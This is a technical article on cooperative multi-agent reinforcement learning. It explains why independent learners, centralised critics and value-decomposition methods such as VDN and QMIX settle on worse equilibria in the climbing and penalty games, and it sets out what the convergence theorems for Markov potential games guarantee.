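Once agent 1 reliably chooses row 1, agent 2 can raise the reward to 6 by switching to column 2. Once agent 2 reliably chooses column 2, agent 1 can raise it to 7 by switching to row 2. Neither agent can then increase the reward by changing only its own action.

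Claus and Boutilier observed this path in a simulation of about 2,500 interactions. Their agents used Boltzmann exploration, which picks actions with higher estimated values more often and becomes less random as a "temperature" parameter falls. The agents first played the cell worth 5, then moved to the one worth 6, and then to the one worth 7, where they stayed.

### How exploration can stop the climb

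Each step of the climb assumes that the partner is predictable, but agents have to explore while they learn. Let $e$ be the exploration rate of both agents. If agent 1 prefers row 1, column 2 earns agent 2 an average of 6 when agent 1 does not explore and $-17/3$ when it does. Column 3 earns 5 and $5/3$. Agent 2 therefore moves from column 3 to column 2 only if

$$6(1-e) - \tfrac{17}{3}e > 5(1-e) + \tfrac{5}{3}e, \quad \text{that is, if } e < \tfrac{3}{25}$$

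The next step is more delicate, because row 2 risks a penalty that row 1 avoids. With agent 2 preferring column 2, agent 1 moves from row 1 to row 2 only if

$$7(1-e) - \tfrac{23}{3}e > 6(1-e) + \tfrac{11}{3}e, \quad \text{that is, if } e < \tfrac{3}{37}$$

Agents that start from random play and then hold their exploration rate fixed therefore end up in different places:

| Exploration rate | Cell where the climb stops |
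|---|---|
| Above 12% | 5 |
| Between 8.1% and 12% | 6 |
| Below 8.1% | 7 |

At an exploration rate of 10%, for example, both agents have correct estimates and no reason to change their preferred actions, which lead to the cell worth 6. That cell is an equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which each agent must act at random a tenth of the time. It is not an equilibrium of the climbing game, even though the agents' rewards have levelled off, because agent 1 could gain by changing its policy if a researcher switched exploration off to evaluate the agents.

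Gradually reducing exploration removes this obstacle in principle. Claus and Boutilier state a theorem that the probability of agents playing a deterministic equilibrium approaches 1 if they try every action infinitely often, reduce exploration towards zero and lower their learning rates at a suitable pace. They argue that in any non-equilibrium cell, some agent has a better reply, which it will eventually discover during a period when its partner is not exploring.

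However, they warn that the guarantee may have little practical value in complicated games. Agents that explore less take longer to collect evidence for the next step, and a lower learning rate reduces the effect of each new observation. The theorem also covers any deterministic equilibrium, so it holds whether the agents stop at 7 or reach 11.

### Why the climb does not continue to 11

From the cell worth 7, reaching 11 would require both agents to change at once. Suppose that agent 2 plays column 1 with probability $p$ and column 2 otherwise. Agent 1's three actions then earn

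$$\text{row 1: } 6-6p, \qquad \text{row 2: } 7-37p, \qquad \text{row 3: } 41p-30$$

Row 3 is the best of the three rows only when $p$, the probability that agent 2 plays column 1, exceeds 36/47, or about 77%. Ordinary exploration cannot raise $p$ that high, because an agent that prefers column 2 and explores at rate $e$ plays column 1 with probability $e/3$, which is at most one third. At every exploration rate, row 3's average payoff is negative and row 1's is positive. Most of the nine algorithms that Papoudakis and colleagues tested averaged 7 per step in this game.

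The equilibrium worth 11 withstands more exploration than the one worth 7. Agents that started at the better equilibrium would stay there as long as they explored less than 11/21 of the time, or about 52%, whereas agents at the worse one would stay only if they explored less than 8.1% of the time. Agents miss the better equilibrium because learning from random play leads them away from it.

The safe actions, row 1 and column 3, are responsible for this. Without them, the game has two actions per agent:

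| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 |
| **Row 3** | 11 | −30 |

Against a random partner, row 3 now earns −9.5 and row 2 earns −11.5, and the same holds for columns 1 and 2. Both agents therefore move towards 11. As in Braess's paradox, adding options makes the outcome worse, although here neither added option is part of a deterministic equilibrium.

Risk dominance can't fully predict where learning ends. Garrido-Merchán describes noisy independent learning as selecting the risk-dominant equilibrium instead of the payoff-dominant one. But in the climbing game, the equilibrium with payoff 11 is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant when compared directly with the equilibrium with payoff 7, since an agent that deviates alone loses 41 from the first and 37 from the second. This comparison fails to predict where learning ends because it leaves out the third action,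 where learning starts.

### The penalty game

In the penalty game, the danger comes from having two good equilibria. Against a random partner, row 1 and row 3 each earn $(k+10)/3$ on average and row 2 earns $2/3$. The safe row looks better when

$$\frac{k+10}{3} < \frac{2}{3}, \quad \text{that is, when } k < -8$$

The game is symmetric, so agent 2 faces the same choice. A risky action appears to be worth −5 when $k = -25$ and −30 when $k = -100$. Both agents then settle on the safe actions and receive 2.

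Taking risks more often helps only if the agents also agree on a corner. If agent 2 played only columns 2 and 3, row 1 would be agent 1's best choice once column 3 had a probability above 1/6, whatever the size of the penalty. But if agent 2 splits its risky choices evenly between columns 1 and 3, row 1's expected payoff is a positive multiple of $k+10$. When $k$ is below −10, that payoff is negative however often agent 2 takes risks.

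Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials at each of several penalties between 0 and −100 and measured how often agents reached one of the good equilibria. At −100, agents were virtually certain to converge to the safe equilibrium. They reached a good equilibrium more often as the penalty approached zero, because a few lucky early rewards could make a risky action look attractive.

Exploration can also make agents leave a good equilibrium. If agent 2 prefers column 3 and explores at rate $e$, agent 1 keeps preferring row 1 only while $e$ is below $30/(22-k)$. This threshold is 64% for $k=-25$ and 25% for $k=-100$. Agents that find the better equilibrium early in training may therefore not stay there if they are still exploring heavily.

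### Relative overgeneralisation

In all these cases, an agent prefers an action because it does well on average against a partner's varied behaviour, even though another action does better with a well-coordinated partner. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to agents adapting too cautiously to partners whose behaviour is noisy or does not match their own.

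An agent can settle on the worse equilibrium even if it estimates rewards correctly. Row 3 of the climbing game is worth −6.3 against a random partner, and more data from the same partner only makes that estimate more precise. The agent may also have received the reward of 11 many times. It is misled because the partner's present behaviour is a poor guide to how the partner would respond if the agent played row 3 often.

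Christianos and colleagues point out that this is a particular problem at the start of training for policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust action probabilities directly. Their initial policies are almost uniform, and many of these algorithms add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping behaviour random. By the time the policies become predictable, agents may already have learned to avoid the actions that require coordination.

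Learning agents can also settle on the worse equilibrium without large penalties. *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini et al., 2019) uses a version of the climbing game for $n$ agents with no negative rewards. Each agent has one ambitious action and two safe ones. The team receives $n$ if all agents choose the ambitious action, $n/2$ if none do, and 0 if only some do.

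Against random partners, the ambitious action pays off only if all $n-1$ others choose it too, which has probability $(1/3)^{n-1}$. A safe action pays off if all the others also play safe, which has probability $(2/3)^{n-1}$. Dividing the average reward of a safe action by that of the ambitious one gives

$$\frac{\frac{n}{2}\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{n-1}}{n\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{n-1}} = 2^{\,n-2}$$

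The ambitious outcome is always worth twice the safe one. Even so, the safe and ambitious actions look equally good with two agents, and the safe action looks 16 times better with six. Each additional agent doubles that ratio.

### Why a centralised critic does not remove the problem

Averaging over a partner's actions may mislead an agent, but recording those actions helped only slightly when Claus and Boutilier tested it in a simple coordination game. Their "joint action learners" did little better than independent learners. A joint action learner estimates a separate value for every cell of the table and counts how often its partner has chosen each action. To choose its own action, however, it weights the cell values by those frequencies and adds them up, which gives nearly the same number that an independent learner would have estimated directly.

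Modern algorithms with centralised critics have the same weakness. If the critic values a joint action at $Q(a_1, a_2)$, the expected update to agent 1's policy in a game with one state is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(a_1,a_2)\,\nabla\log\pi_1(a_1)\right] = \sum_{a_1} \pi_1(a_1)\,\nabla\log\pi_1(a_1) \sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2)\,Q(a_1,a_2)$$

The term $\nabla\log\pi_1(a_1)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes action $a_1$ more likely, and the inner sum determines how strongly the update pushes that way. This sum is the average value of $a_1$ over the partner's current policy, which is what a critic trained on agent 1's actions alone would learn. So even if the centralised critic correctly values (row 3, column 1) at 11, row 3 enters the update at −6.3 when the partner is random.

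*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that centralized and decentralized critics produce the same expected policy gradient in games with many steps too, once both have learned the correct values. In 50 runs of each method on the climbing game, both ended at the cell worth 5. A single controller choosing both actions always found the cell worth 11.

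The climb probably stopped at 5 because policy gradients are very slow to restore an action that has become rare. With the usual parameterisation, the size of an action's update is proportional to its current probability. If the other two rows are equally likely, column 2 becomes better than column 3 only once row 1 has a probability of about 92%, and by then agent 2 has had a long time to abandon column 2.

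The paper also proves that individual updates are at least as noisy with a centralised critic as with a separate critic for each agent. Against a random partner, a critic for agent 1 alone always values row 3 at −6.3. A centralised critic returns 11, −30 or 0, depending on the partner's action. These values have the same mean, but their standard deviation is about 17.

These results assume perfectly trained critics. In practice, a centralised critic can be easier to train because the partner's choices do not add noise to its targets. A follow-up, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds that the equality holds for critics that receive all the agents' histories of observations and actions. When agents observe only part of the environment, a critic that receives only the environment's state can push the policies in the wrong direction on average. This distinction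 does not matter in the climbing game, where nothing is hidden from the agents.

MADDPG also averages over partner actions, but it takes them from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. According to *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018), this averaging leaves the algorithm open to relative overgeneralisation. *FACMAC* (2020) notes that the stored actions may also differ drastically from what the partners would do now. An agent can therefore keep avoiding a risky action because of how its partner behaved early in training.

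*Learning Explicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the term "centralised-decentralised mismatch" for the general problem that other agents' exploration or poor policies distort the updates from a centralised critic. A remedy has to change which partner actions are averaged over or how much weight each receives.

### Additive value decomposition

Value decomposition leads to the same problem in a different way. With two agents, VDN approximates the value of each joint action by the sum $Q_1(a_1) + Q_2(a_2)$, and each agent picks the action that maximizes its own term.

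Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derive the sum that minimises the squared error when agents collect data by exploring independently. Apart from a constant, each agent's value for an action is the average value of that action over the partners' actions in the data. For a one-step game with two agents and uniformly random data, the best fit is

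$$Q_{\text{fit}}(\text{row}, \text{column}) = \text{row average} + \text{column average} - \text{overall average}$$

Choosing the highest fitted value therefore means choosing the row and the column with the best averages. In the climbing game, these meet at the cell worth 5. The fitted value is 8.8 for that cell and −9.2 for the cell worth 11.

More data does not improve this result, but training VDN on data from the agents' current behaviour can, because the averages then change along with the policies. These are the same averages that independent learners use, so in this game VDN follows the same path as independent learning, and the thresholds of 3/25 and 3/37 still apply.

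In games with many steps, a poor value estimate for one state can also lead to bad decisions in earlier ones. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) tested a game in which one agent first chose which of two small games the team would play. Every outcome in the first game was worth 7. In the second, the best outcome was worth 8 and the others at most 1. After 5,000 episodes of fully random exploration, VDN estimated the second game's best outcome at only 6.51, so the agent chose the first game and the team got 7 instead of 8.

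### QMIX and the monotonicity limit

QMIX's mixing network allows more complicated combinations than a sum, but its joint value $Q_{\text{tot}}$ must satisfy

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Under this monotonicity condition, raising one agent's value never lowers the joint value. QMIX solves the two-step example, where each agent does better by choosing the second action, whatever the other does.

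The condition also means that an agent's ranking of its actions cannot depend on what the others are doing at the same moment. In the climbing game, row 3 beats row 2 by 41 points against column 1 but loses to it by 37 against column 2, so no monotonic combination can reproduce both rankings.

QMIX must therefore compromise. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, model an idealised version that knows the true value of every joint action and finds the monotonic function with the smallest squared error, counting all joint actions equally. Comparing the best fit for every possible ranking of the rows and columns gives the following result for the climbing game, with the additive fit for comparison:

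| Cell | True value | Best additive fit | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3, column 1 | 11 | −9.2 | 4.25 |
| Row 2, column 2 | 7 | −9.9 | −17.7 |
| Row 1, column 2 | 6 | 1.4 | 4.25 |
| Row 1, column 3 | 5 | 8.8 | 5 |

The monotonic fit has a lower total squared error, 997 instead of 1,576, but it also selects the cell with a payoff of 5. To select the cell with a payoff of 11, it would have to rank row 3 and column 1 highest. It would then have to assign each −30 cell a value at least as high as those of neighbouring cells with payoffs of 6 and 7, which would raise the error above 1,300. Because every cell counts equally, getting one value right does not make up for several large errors elsewhere.

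The example in *Weighted QMIX* does not demonstrate this failure. It is a three-by-three game that pays 8 for one joint action, −12 if only one agent plays its part of that action, and 0 otherwise. The paper presents a monotonic fit that assigns −12 to the best joint action and has a squared error of 400. Another monotonic fit, which assigns 8 to that joint action and −6 to the other eight, has a squared error of 288 and selects the right joint action. The paper's general claim still holds, as the climbing game shows.

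In practice, QMIX weights each joint action roughly in proportion to how often it appears in the replay buffer, so its estimates are more accurate for the joint actions the agents usually take. If they have stopped trying row 3 and column 1 together, the value of that pair has almost no influence on the fit.

Other decompositions can represent more games. QPLEX, for instance, requires only that the agents' individual choices together form the best joint action, and Wang and colleagues prove that an idealised algorithm with this property converges to the optimum. But a network that can represent the right values may not learn them. *Heterogeneous Value Decomposition Policy Fusion for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2025) found that the expressive methods Weighted QMIX and ResQ still misestimated values in a three-by-three game and could miss the best joint action, perhaps because they were not trained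 enough.

Castellini and colleagues also found, in their six-agent game, that a network can fail to learn values it is able to represent. They trained several kinds of decomposition on 100,000 joint actions drawn uniformly at random. Only the network with a component for every pair of agents learned the correct value and rank of the best joint action. A network with a component for every group of three gave that action a large negative value, even though groups of three can represent everything that pairs can. The best joint action is one of 729, so it appeared only about 137 times in the data, and a large error on it could have little effect on a network's average error.

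## What do the convergence theorems guarantee?

The main convergence theorems guarantee that, in certain classes of games, learning agents come close to some Nash equilibrium whatever policies they start from. This rules out endless cycling like that in matching pennies, but the equilibrium can be far worse than the best outcome. A few theorems do guarantee the best joint policy in common-reward games, but only under an extra assumption, usually that agents can condition their choices on one another's actions.

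### Markov potential games

Leonardos and colleagues proved their theorem for Markov potential games. Such a game has one function $\Phi$, the potential, that records every agent's gain or loss from changing its own policy:

$$\Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) = G_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - G_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})$$

The equation must hold for every agent $i$, for any two policies $\pi_i$ and $\pi_i'$ of that agent, for any policies $\pi_{-i}$ of the others, and from every starting state. If agent 2 raises its own return by 3, the potential also rises by 3. An equivalent condition is that each agent's return splits into the potential and a part that the agent cannot influence:

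$$G_i(\pi) = \Phi(\pi) + U_i(\pi_{-i})$$

In a common-reward game, the shared return can serve as the potential. In other games, the potential may have little to do with how well the agents do as a group. The potentials in this table come from following single-agent switches through the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, with the lowest value set to zero:

| Game | Outcome | Rewards | Potential |
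|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | both hunt the stag | 4, 4 | 1 |
| | one hunts each | 0, 3 | 0 |
| | both hunt hares | 2, 2 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | both cooperate | 3, 3 | 0 |
| | one defects | 0, 5 | 2 |
| | both defect | 1, 1 | 3 |

In the stag hunt, the potential is highest at the worse equilibrium. The values 1 and 2 are what a hunter loses by deviating alone from each equilibrium, so the potential is higher at the risk-dominant one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the potential is highest at mutual defection and lowest at mutual cooperation. An algorithm that always maximised the potential would therefore produce the worse equilibrium in the stag hunt and the only equilibrium, a bad one, in the prisoner's dilemma.

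Matching pennies has no potential function. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. From any of the four cells of the payoff matrix, the loser gains 2 by switching, and four such switches lead back to the first cell. A potential function would have to rise by 8 over the four switches and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

Adding states makes the condition harder to check, because actions also affect which state comes next. In one example by Leonardos and colleagues, agent A receives 2 at every step in the first state and agent B receives 2 at every step in the second. Each state on its own is a potential game, because the agents' actions don't affect their rewards in that state. But the game changes state when their actions differ and stays in the same state when they match, so the agents are in effect playing matching pennies over the next state. Every Markov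 potential game has an equilibrium in deterministic policies, and this game has none, so it is not a Markov potential game. Conversely, a Markov potential game can include a state in which the agents' interests conflict completely, for instance if the next state pays each agent what the other has just received.

It is sufficient that all agents receive the same reward, or that every state is a potential game and the agents' actions do not affect the transitions.

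### How the proof works

Each agent runs projected gradient ascent on its own return. Its policy is a list of action probabilities for each state, and it updates all of them at once:

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)} = P\left(\pi_i^{(t)} + \eta\, \nabla_{\pi_i} G_i(\pi^{(t)})\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\pi_i} G_i$ is the direction of change in agent $i$'s probabilities that raises its return fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. The projection $P$ moves the result to the nearest valid set of probabilities. All agents update simultaneously, and none needs access to the others' rewards or policies.

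The proof first shows that these $n$ independent steps are equivalent to one gradient step on the potential $\Phi$. This holds because $U_i$ does not depend on agent $i$'s policy, so $G_i$ and $\Phi$ have the same gradient with respect to that policy, and because the projection works separately for each agent.

The next ingredient is smoothness, a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Leonardos and colleagues show that moving the joint policy by some distance changes the gradient of $\Phi$ by at most $\beta$ times that distance, where

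$$\beta = \frac{2 n \gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

and $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions that any agent has. With a step size of $1/\beta$, the agents cannot overshoot, and every update that moves the policies raises the potential. If $g$ is the length of the update divided by the step size, the potential rises by at least $g^2/(2\beta)$. It cannot rise forever. If $\Phi_{\max}$ is the most it can rise in total, then at least one of the first $T$ updates must satisfy

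$$g^2 \le \frac{2\beta\, \Phi_{\max}}{T}$$

After that update, the agents are close to a stationary point, where no small change to the policies raises the potential noticeably.

A stationary point could still be a poor place for an individual agent, because small changes might not help where a large one would. Leonardos and colleagues exclude this with a property known from single-agent reinforcement learning, called gradient domination. While the other agents' policies stay fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If $\pi_i^*$ is its best response, then

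$$\Phi(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi) \le \frac{D}{1-\gamma}\, \max_{\pi_i'}\, (\pi_i' - \pi_i)^{\top} \nabla_{\pi_i} \Phi(\pi)$$

The left side is the most that agent $i$ could gain by any change to its own policy, however large. The right side depends only on the slope at the current policy. At a stationary point, no slope leads upwards, so no agent can gain by changing its own policy, and the point is a Nash equilibrium.

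The number $D$ measures how well the starting states cover the game. It is the largest factor by which the share of time agents spend in a state can exceed the probability of starting there. If agents can reach a state in which the game never starts, $D$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A gradient gives no information about a better route through states the agents never visit.

### The number of iterations

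Putting the pieces together gives the theorem. If the agents use a step size of $1/\beta$, then at least one of the first

$$T = \frac{16\, n\, \gamma\, D^2\, S\, A_{\max}\, \Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\, \varepsilon^2}$$

iterations produces an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. Here $n$ is the number of agents, $S$ the number of states and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The number of iterations grows with $n A_{\max}$ instead of the number of joint actions. For eight agents with four actions each, $n A_{\max}$ is 32, while the number of joint actions is 65,536.

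Halving ε multiplies the bound by four, while raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 110,000 if everything else stays the same. The theorem also does not identify which of the $T$ iterations is the good one, so a researcher would have to check the agents' best responses along the way to find it.

This version assumes that agents know their gradients exactly. Real agents have to estimate them from sampled episodes, and the bound on the number of iterations then grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving ε multiplies it by 64. The extra factor arises because the usual gradient estimate becomes extremely noisy when an action's probability is close to zero. Each agent therefore mixes in random exploration at a rate of $\varepsilon^2$, which keeps the variance of the estimate to the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. To average out this noise, the agents need steps of size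 proportional to $\varepsilon^4$. Since the number of steps times their size has to be of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, the number of steps is of order $1/\varepsilon^6$.

When agents learn from samples, the guarantee holds on average over training runs. Leonardos and colleagues also give a version that holds with probability $1-\delta$, but it needs $1/\delta^4$ times as many iterations. Reducing $\delta$, the chance of failure, from 10% to 1% would therefore take 10,000 times as many iterations. They describe this as weaker than it should be, since the number of iterations would ideally grow only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$.

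### Where the guarantee stops

"Global convergence" in the paper's title means that the agents converge from any starting policies, though not necessarily to the best equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues point out that gradient domination, in the form they use, leads to a stationary point of the potential, which is not necessarily its maximum. The inequality compares the current joint policy only with those that one agent could reach by changing its own policy. A single controller choosing everyone's actions would satisfy a similar inequality for joint changes, and so could not get stuck at a stationary point below the maximum.

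The climbing game shows the difference. Its potential is the reward itself because the agents share a common reward. Suppose the agents are playing row 2 and column 2, which gives a reward of 7. Agent 1's gradient consists of the rewards for the three rows against column 2 (6, 7 and −30), and agent 2's consists of the rewards for the three columns against row 2 (−30, 7 and 0). Both agents already put all their probability on the action with the highest entry, so the update doesn't change their policies. The theorem's conclusion holds from the first iteration, even with ε equal to zero, but the agents' reward stays 4 below the maximum of 11.

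Agents that start from uniformly random play and follow exact gradients in small steps climb from 5 to 7, as independent learners do at low exploration rates, and then stop. Unlike the policy-gradient agents in the comparison of critics, they don't stall at 5, because projected gradient ascent changes the probabilities directly, so a rare action's probability can recover at full speed.

The theorem rules out the cell worth 5 only if ε is small. The most either agent could gain there by switching alone is 1. Leonardos and colleagues scale rewards to lie between −1 and 1, which makes this gain 1/30, or about 0.033. With an ε of 0.04, the cell therefore counts as an approximate equilibrium.

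Later work keeps the same target. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) improves the convergence rates, and *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) extends the approach to games that only approximately have a potential. Nash regret is the sum over training of the largest gain any agent could have made by changing only its own policy. Agents that settle on 7 in the climbing game add nothing to their Nash regret, although they earn 4 less than the best outcome at every step.

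Leonardos and colleagues left open how bounds on the price of anarchy carry over to Markov potential games, and whether most starting policies lead to deterministic equilibria, as they do in some potential games without states.

### The congestion experiment

Leonardos and colleagues tested their algorithm on a game with eight agents, four facilities and two states. At every step, each agent chooses a facility and earns that facility's weight times the number of agents there, so agents prefer crowded facilities. Facility D has the highest weight, followed by C, B and A. If more than four agents choose the same facility, the game moves from a "safe" state to a "distancing" state, where every reward is lower by a large constant. To return to the safe state, the agents must spread out with two at each facility.

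The agents learned the same behaviour in all ten runs. In the safe state, four went to C and four to D, which is the arrangement with the highest total reward that does not trigger the distancing state. In the distancing state, two went to each facility.

The game can also have worse equilibria. Suppose that four agents always choose A and four always choose B. An agent that moved to D would be alone there, so it would lose by moving if D's weight is less than four times A's. Moving to the other occupied facility would put five agents there and trigger the distancing state. The runs did not end in such an equilibrium, but the theorem does not rule it out.

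The experiment also doesn't test the theorem directly, because the agents used a step size of 0.0001, roughly 6,300 times larger than the 0.000000016 that the formula for $1/\beta$ gives in this game. The formula for $T$ is just as far from practice, since it would give about $10^{15}$ iterations for an ε of 0.1 even if $D$ and $\Phi_{\max}$ were both 1. The agents did not converge consistently with a step size of 0.001, so the safe range ended somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.001. The bounds are therefore better evidence that convergence happens than of how long it takes.

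### Faster learning with the same limit

Ordinary policy gradients can slow to a crawl when action probabilities approach zero. Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, studied a method that avoids this. In natural policy gradient, each agent multiplies the probability of every action by an exponential factor and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one:

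$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_i^{(t)}(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{\eta\, A_i(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The advantage $A_i(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the agent's average behaviour in state $s$, given the other agents' current policies. Each update increases the probability of a better-than-average action by a fixed percentage, however rare that action has become.

Fox and colleagues prove that the policies themselves converge to a Nash equilibrium if the step size is small enough. This is stronger than proving that some iteration along the way is good, but the result gives no rate of convergence. The final part of the proof also assumes that the fixed points of the update are isolated, which is not true in the climbing game. If agent 2 plays column 3, rows 2 and 3 both give a payoff of 0, so every mixture of the two is a fixed point. None of these mixtures is an equilibrium,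 because row 1 gives a payoff of 5. Agents that start from random play still end at a payoff of 7.

In experiments by Fox and colleagues, natural policy gradient converged much faster than ordinary policy gradient. Four agents had to cross a small road network in which each road gave a lower reward when more agents used it. The ordinary method took about 2,000 iterations to converge and the natural one about 50. With five or more agents, the ordinary method did not converge within 3,000 iterations, while the natural one needed fewer than 100 even with eight. Both this study and that of Leonardos and colleagues plotted the distance between the agents' current policies and their policies at the end of the same run. That distance shrinks to zero at any equilibrium, good or bad, so the curves show how fast the agents converged but not how good the equilibrium was. Fox and colleagues note that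 different starting policies can lead to different final returns.

Agents can keep their updates from interfering with each other by taking small steps or by taking turns. *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Feng and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how simultaneous updates can interfere, using a common-reward game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team receives 2 if the choices differ, 0 if both choose 0 and −1 if both choose 1. If each agent currently chooses 0 more than 60% of the time, each agent's best response is to switch to 1. If both switch at once, the team receives −1, the worst result in the game.

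Kuba and colleagues study a scheme in which agents update one at a time, in an order drawn at random each round, and each takes into account the new policies of those that have already updated. They prove that the team's return never falls from one round to the next and converges to the return of a Nash equilibrium. Because the order is random, every agent has a chance of updating first, so if the joint policy stays the same under every order, no agent can improve on it alone. The theorem covers two existing algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO, which adapt single-agent methods to teams.

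Kuba and colleagues describe algorithms of this kind as solving the cooperative problem, but the theorem guarantees only an equilibrium. In the climbing game, steady improvement is part of the difficulty, because an algorithm that never lets the return fall cannot get from the cell worth 7 to the cell worth 11 by changing one agent's action at a time. Every such route passes through a cell worth 0 or less.

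The theorem also requires each agent to have its own policy. Kuba and colleagues show how much a team can lose when all agents must use the same policy. In their example, an even number $n$ of agents choose 0 or 1, and the team receives 1 only if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other. The best shared policy is to choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, which on average earns $2/2^n$ of the best return, or 1/512 for ten agents. Agents that share parameters avoid this loss if the network also receives each agent's identity as input, because they can then behave differently.

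### When agents see only part of a large population

A more recent theorem for many agents has the same kind of limit. Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, consider one coordinator and $n$ identical local agents, such as a controller and a large team of robots. At each step, the coordinator can observe only $k$ randomly chosen local agents. Each local agent sees its own state and the coordinator's, and all of them use the same policy.

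The algorithm alternates between the two sides. The coordinator uses samples of $k$ agents to learn an approximate best response to the local agents' current policy, and the local agents then learn an approximate best response to the coordinator. The algorithm accepts a new policy only if the estimated return rises by more than a set tolerance, and it stops when neither side can improve by that much. It reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error requires observing about four times as many agents.

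The constants in the bound are large. If the reward at each step is at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, no joint policy can earn more than 10, but the bound on the error stays at or above 10 until $k$ exceeds 40,000. The theorem shows how the error shrinks with $k$, but it gives no useful guarantee for a coordinator that observes a few dozen robots.

Anand and Karmarkar call their target "locally" optimal because the globally optimal policy would generally depend on the states of all $n$ local agents, which nobody in the system can observe. This missing information accounts for only part of the possible shortfall. The alternating procedure may also miss the best pair of policies that use only the available information, because it stops when neither side gains by changing alone, even if both could gain by changing together.

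### Games without a potential

In two-player zero-sum games, every equilibrium gives each player the same value, so reaching any of them is enough. Efficient methods can compute an equilibrium in these games, including those with states.

In general-sum games, where the agents' rewards can have any relation to each other, even finding an equilibrium is hard. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that computing a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum Markov game is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. An efficient method for any PPAD-hard problem would solve every problem in the class efficiently, and computer scientists generally believe that no such method exists. A theorem guaranteeing fast convergence to a Nash equilibrium in all general-sum games is therefore unlikely, which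 is why Leonardos and colleagues, among others, study only games with special structure.

In the climbing game, agents fail because they learn separately and each changes only its own policy, not because of this kind of hardness. Anyone can read the game's best outcome from its payoff table.

For general-sum games, researchers often settle for a weaker target, the coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a joint action at random from a known distribution and tells each agent its part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and play on its own. The agents' actions may be correlated, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each agent randomises independently. Standard methods such as linear programming can often find a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently. According to *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated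 Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025), there are now results showing fast learning of correlated and coarse correlated equilibria in general-sum games, and of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games.

Convergence to a coarse correlated equilibrium protects no better against bad outcomes than convergence to a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the worst coarse correlated equilibrium is at least as bad as the worst Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, a mediator who always tells both hunters to take the hare produces a coarse correlated equilibrium.

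The amount of data needed is a separate obstacle. The most direct approach estimates the whole game from samples and then computes an equilibrium. The number of samples it needs grows with the number of joint actions, which is about 9.8 million for ten agents with five actions each. Chen and colleagues describe newer algorithms that often avoid this growth by choosing adaptively which actions to sample.

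### What it takes to reach the best joint policy

Theorems that guarantee the best joint policy rely on changing either the information agents can condition on or the kind of reward they face. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a graph to specify which agents see the actions of which others before choosing their own.

In the climbing game, suppose that agent 2 sees agent 1's row before choosing a column. Its policy is now a reply to each row instead of a single choice:

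| Agent 1's action | Agent 2's best reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Column 2 | 6 |
| Row 2 | Column 2 | 7 |
| Row 3 | Column 1 | 11 |

Once agent 2 has these replies, row 3 is agent 1's best action, and the team gets 11. Agent 1 no longer has to average over agent 2's actions. Learning no longer stops at the cell worth 7, because agent 2 can improve its reply to row 3 without changing its reply to row 2.

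The general theorem concerns policy iteration, a method that computes the values of the current policies exactly and then improves each agent's policy in turn. The theorem uses a second graph, which connects agents whose actions affect each other's value. If the two graphs together meet a stated condition, and ties between equally good actions do not make the policies alternate forever, the algorithm reaches a globally optimal joint policy in finitely many steps. If the graphs do not meet the condition, the algorithm may not converge, or it may converge to a joint policy that is only locally optimal.

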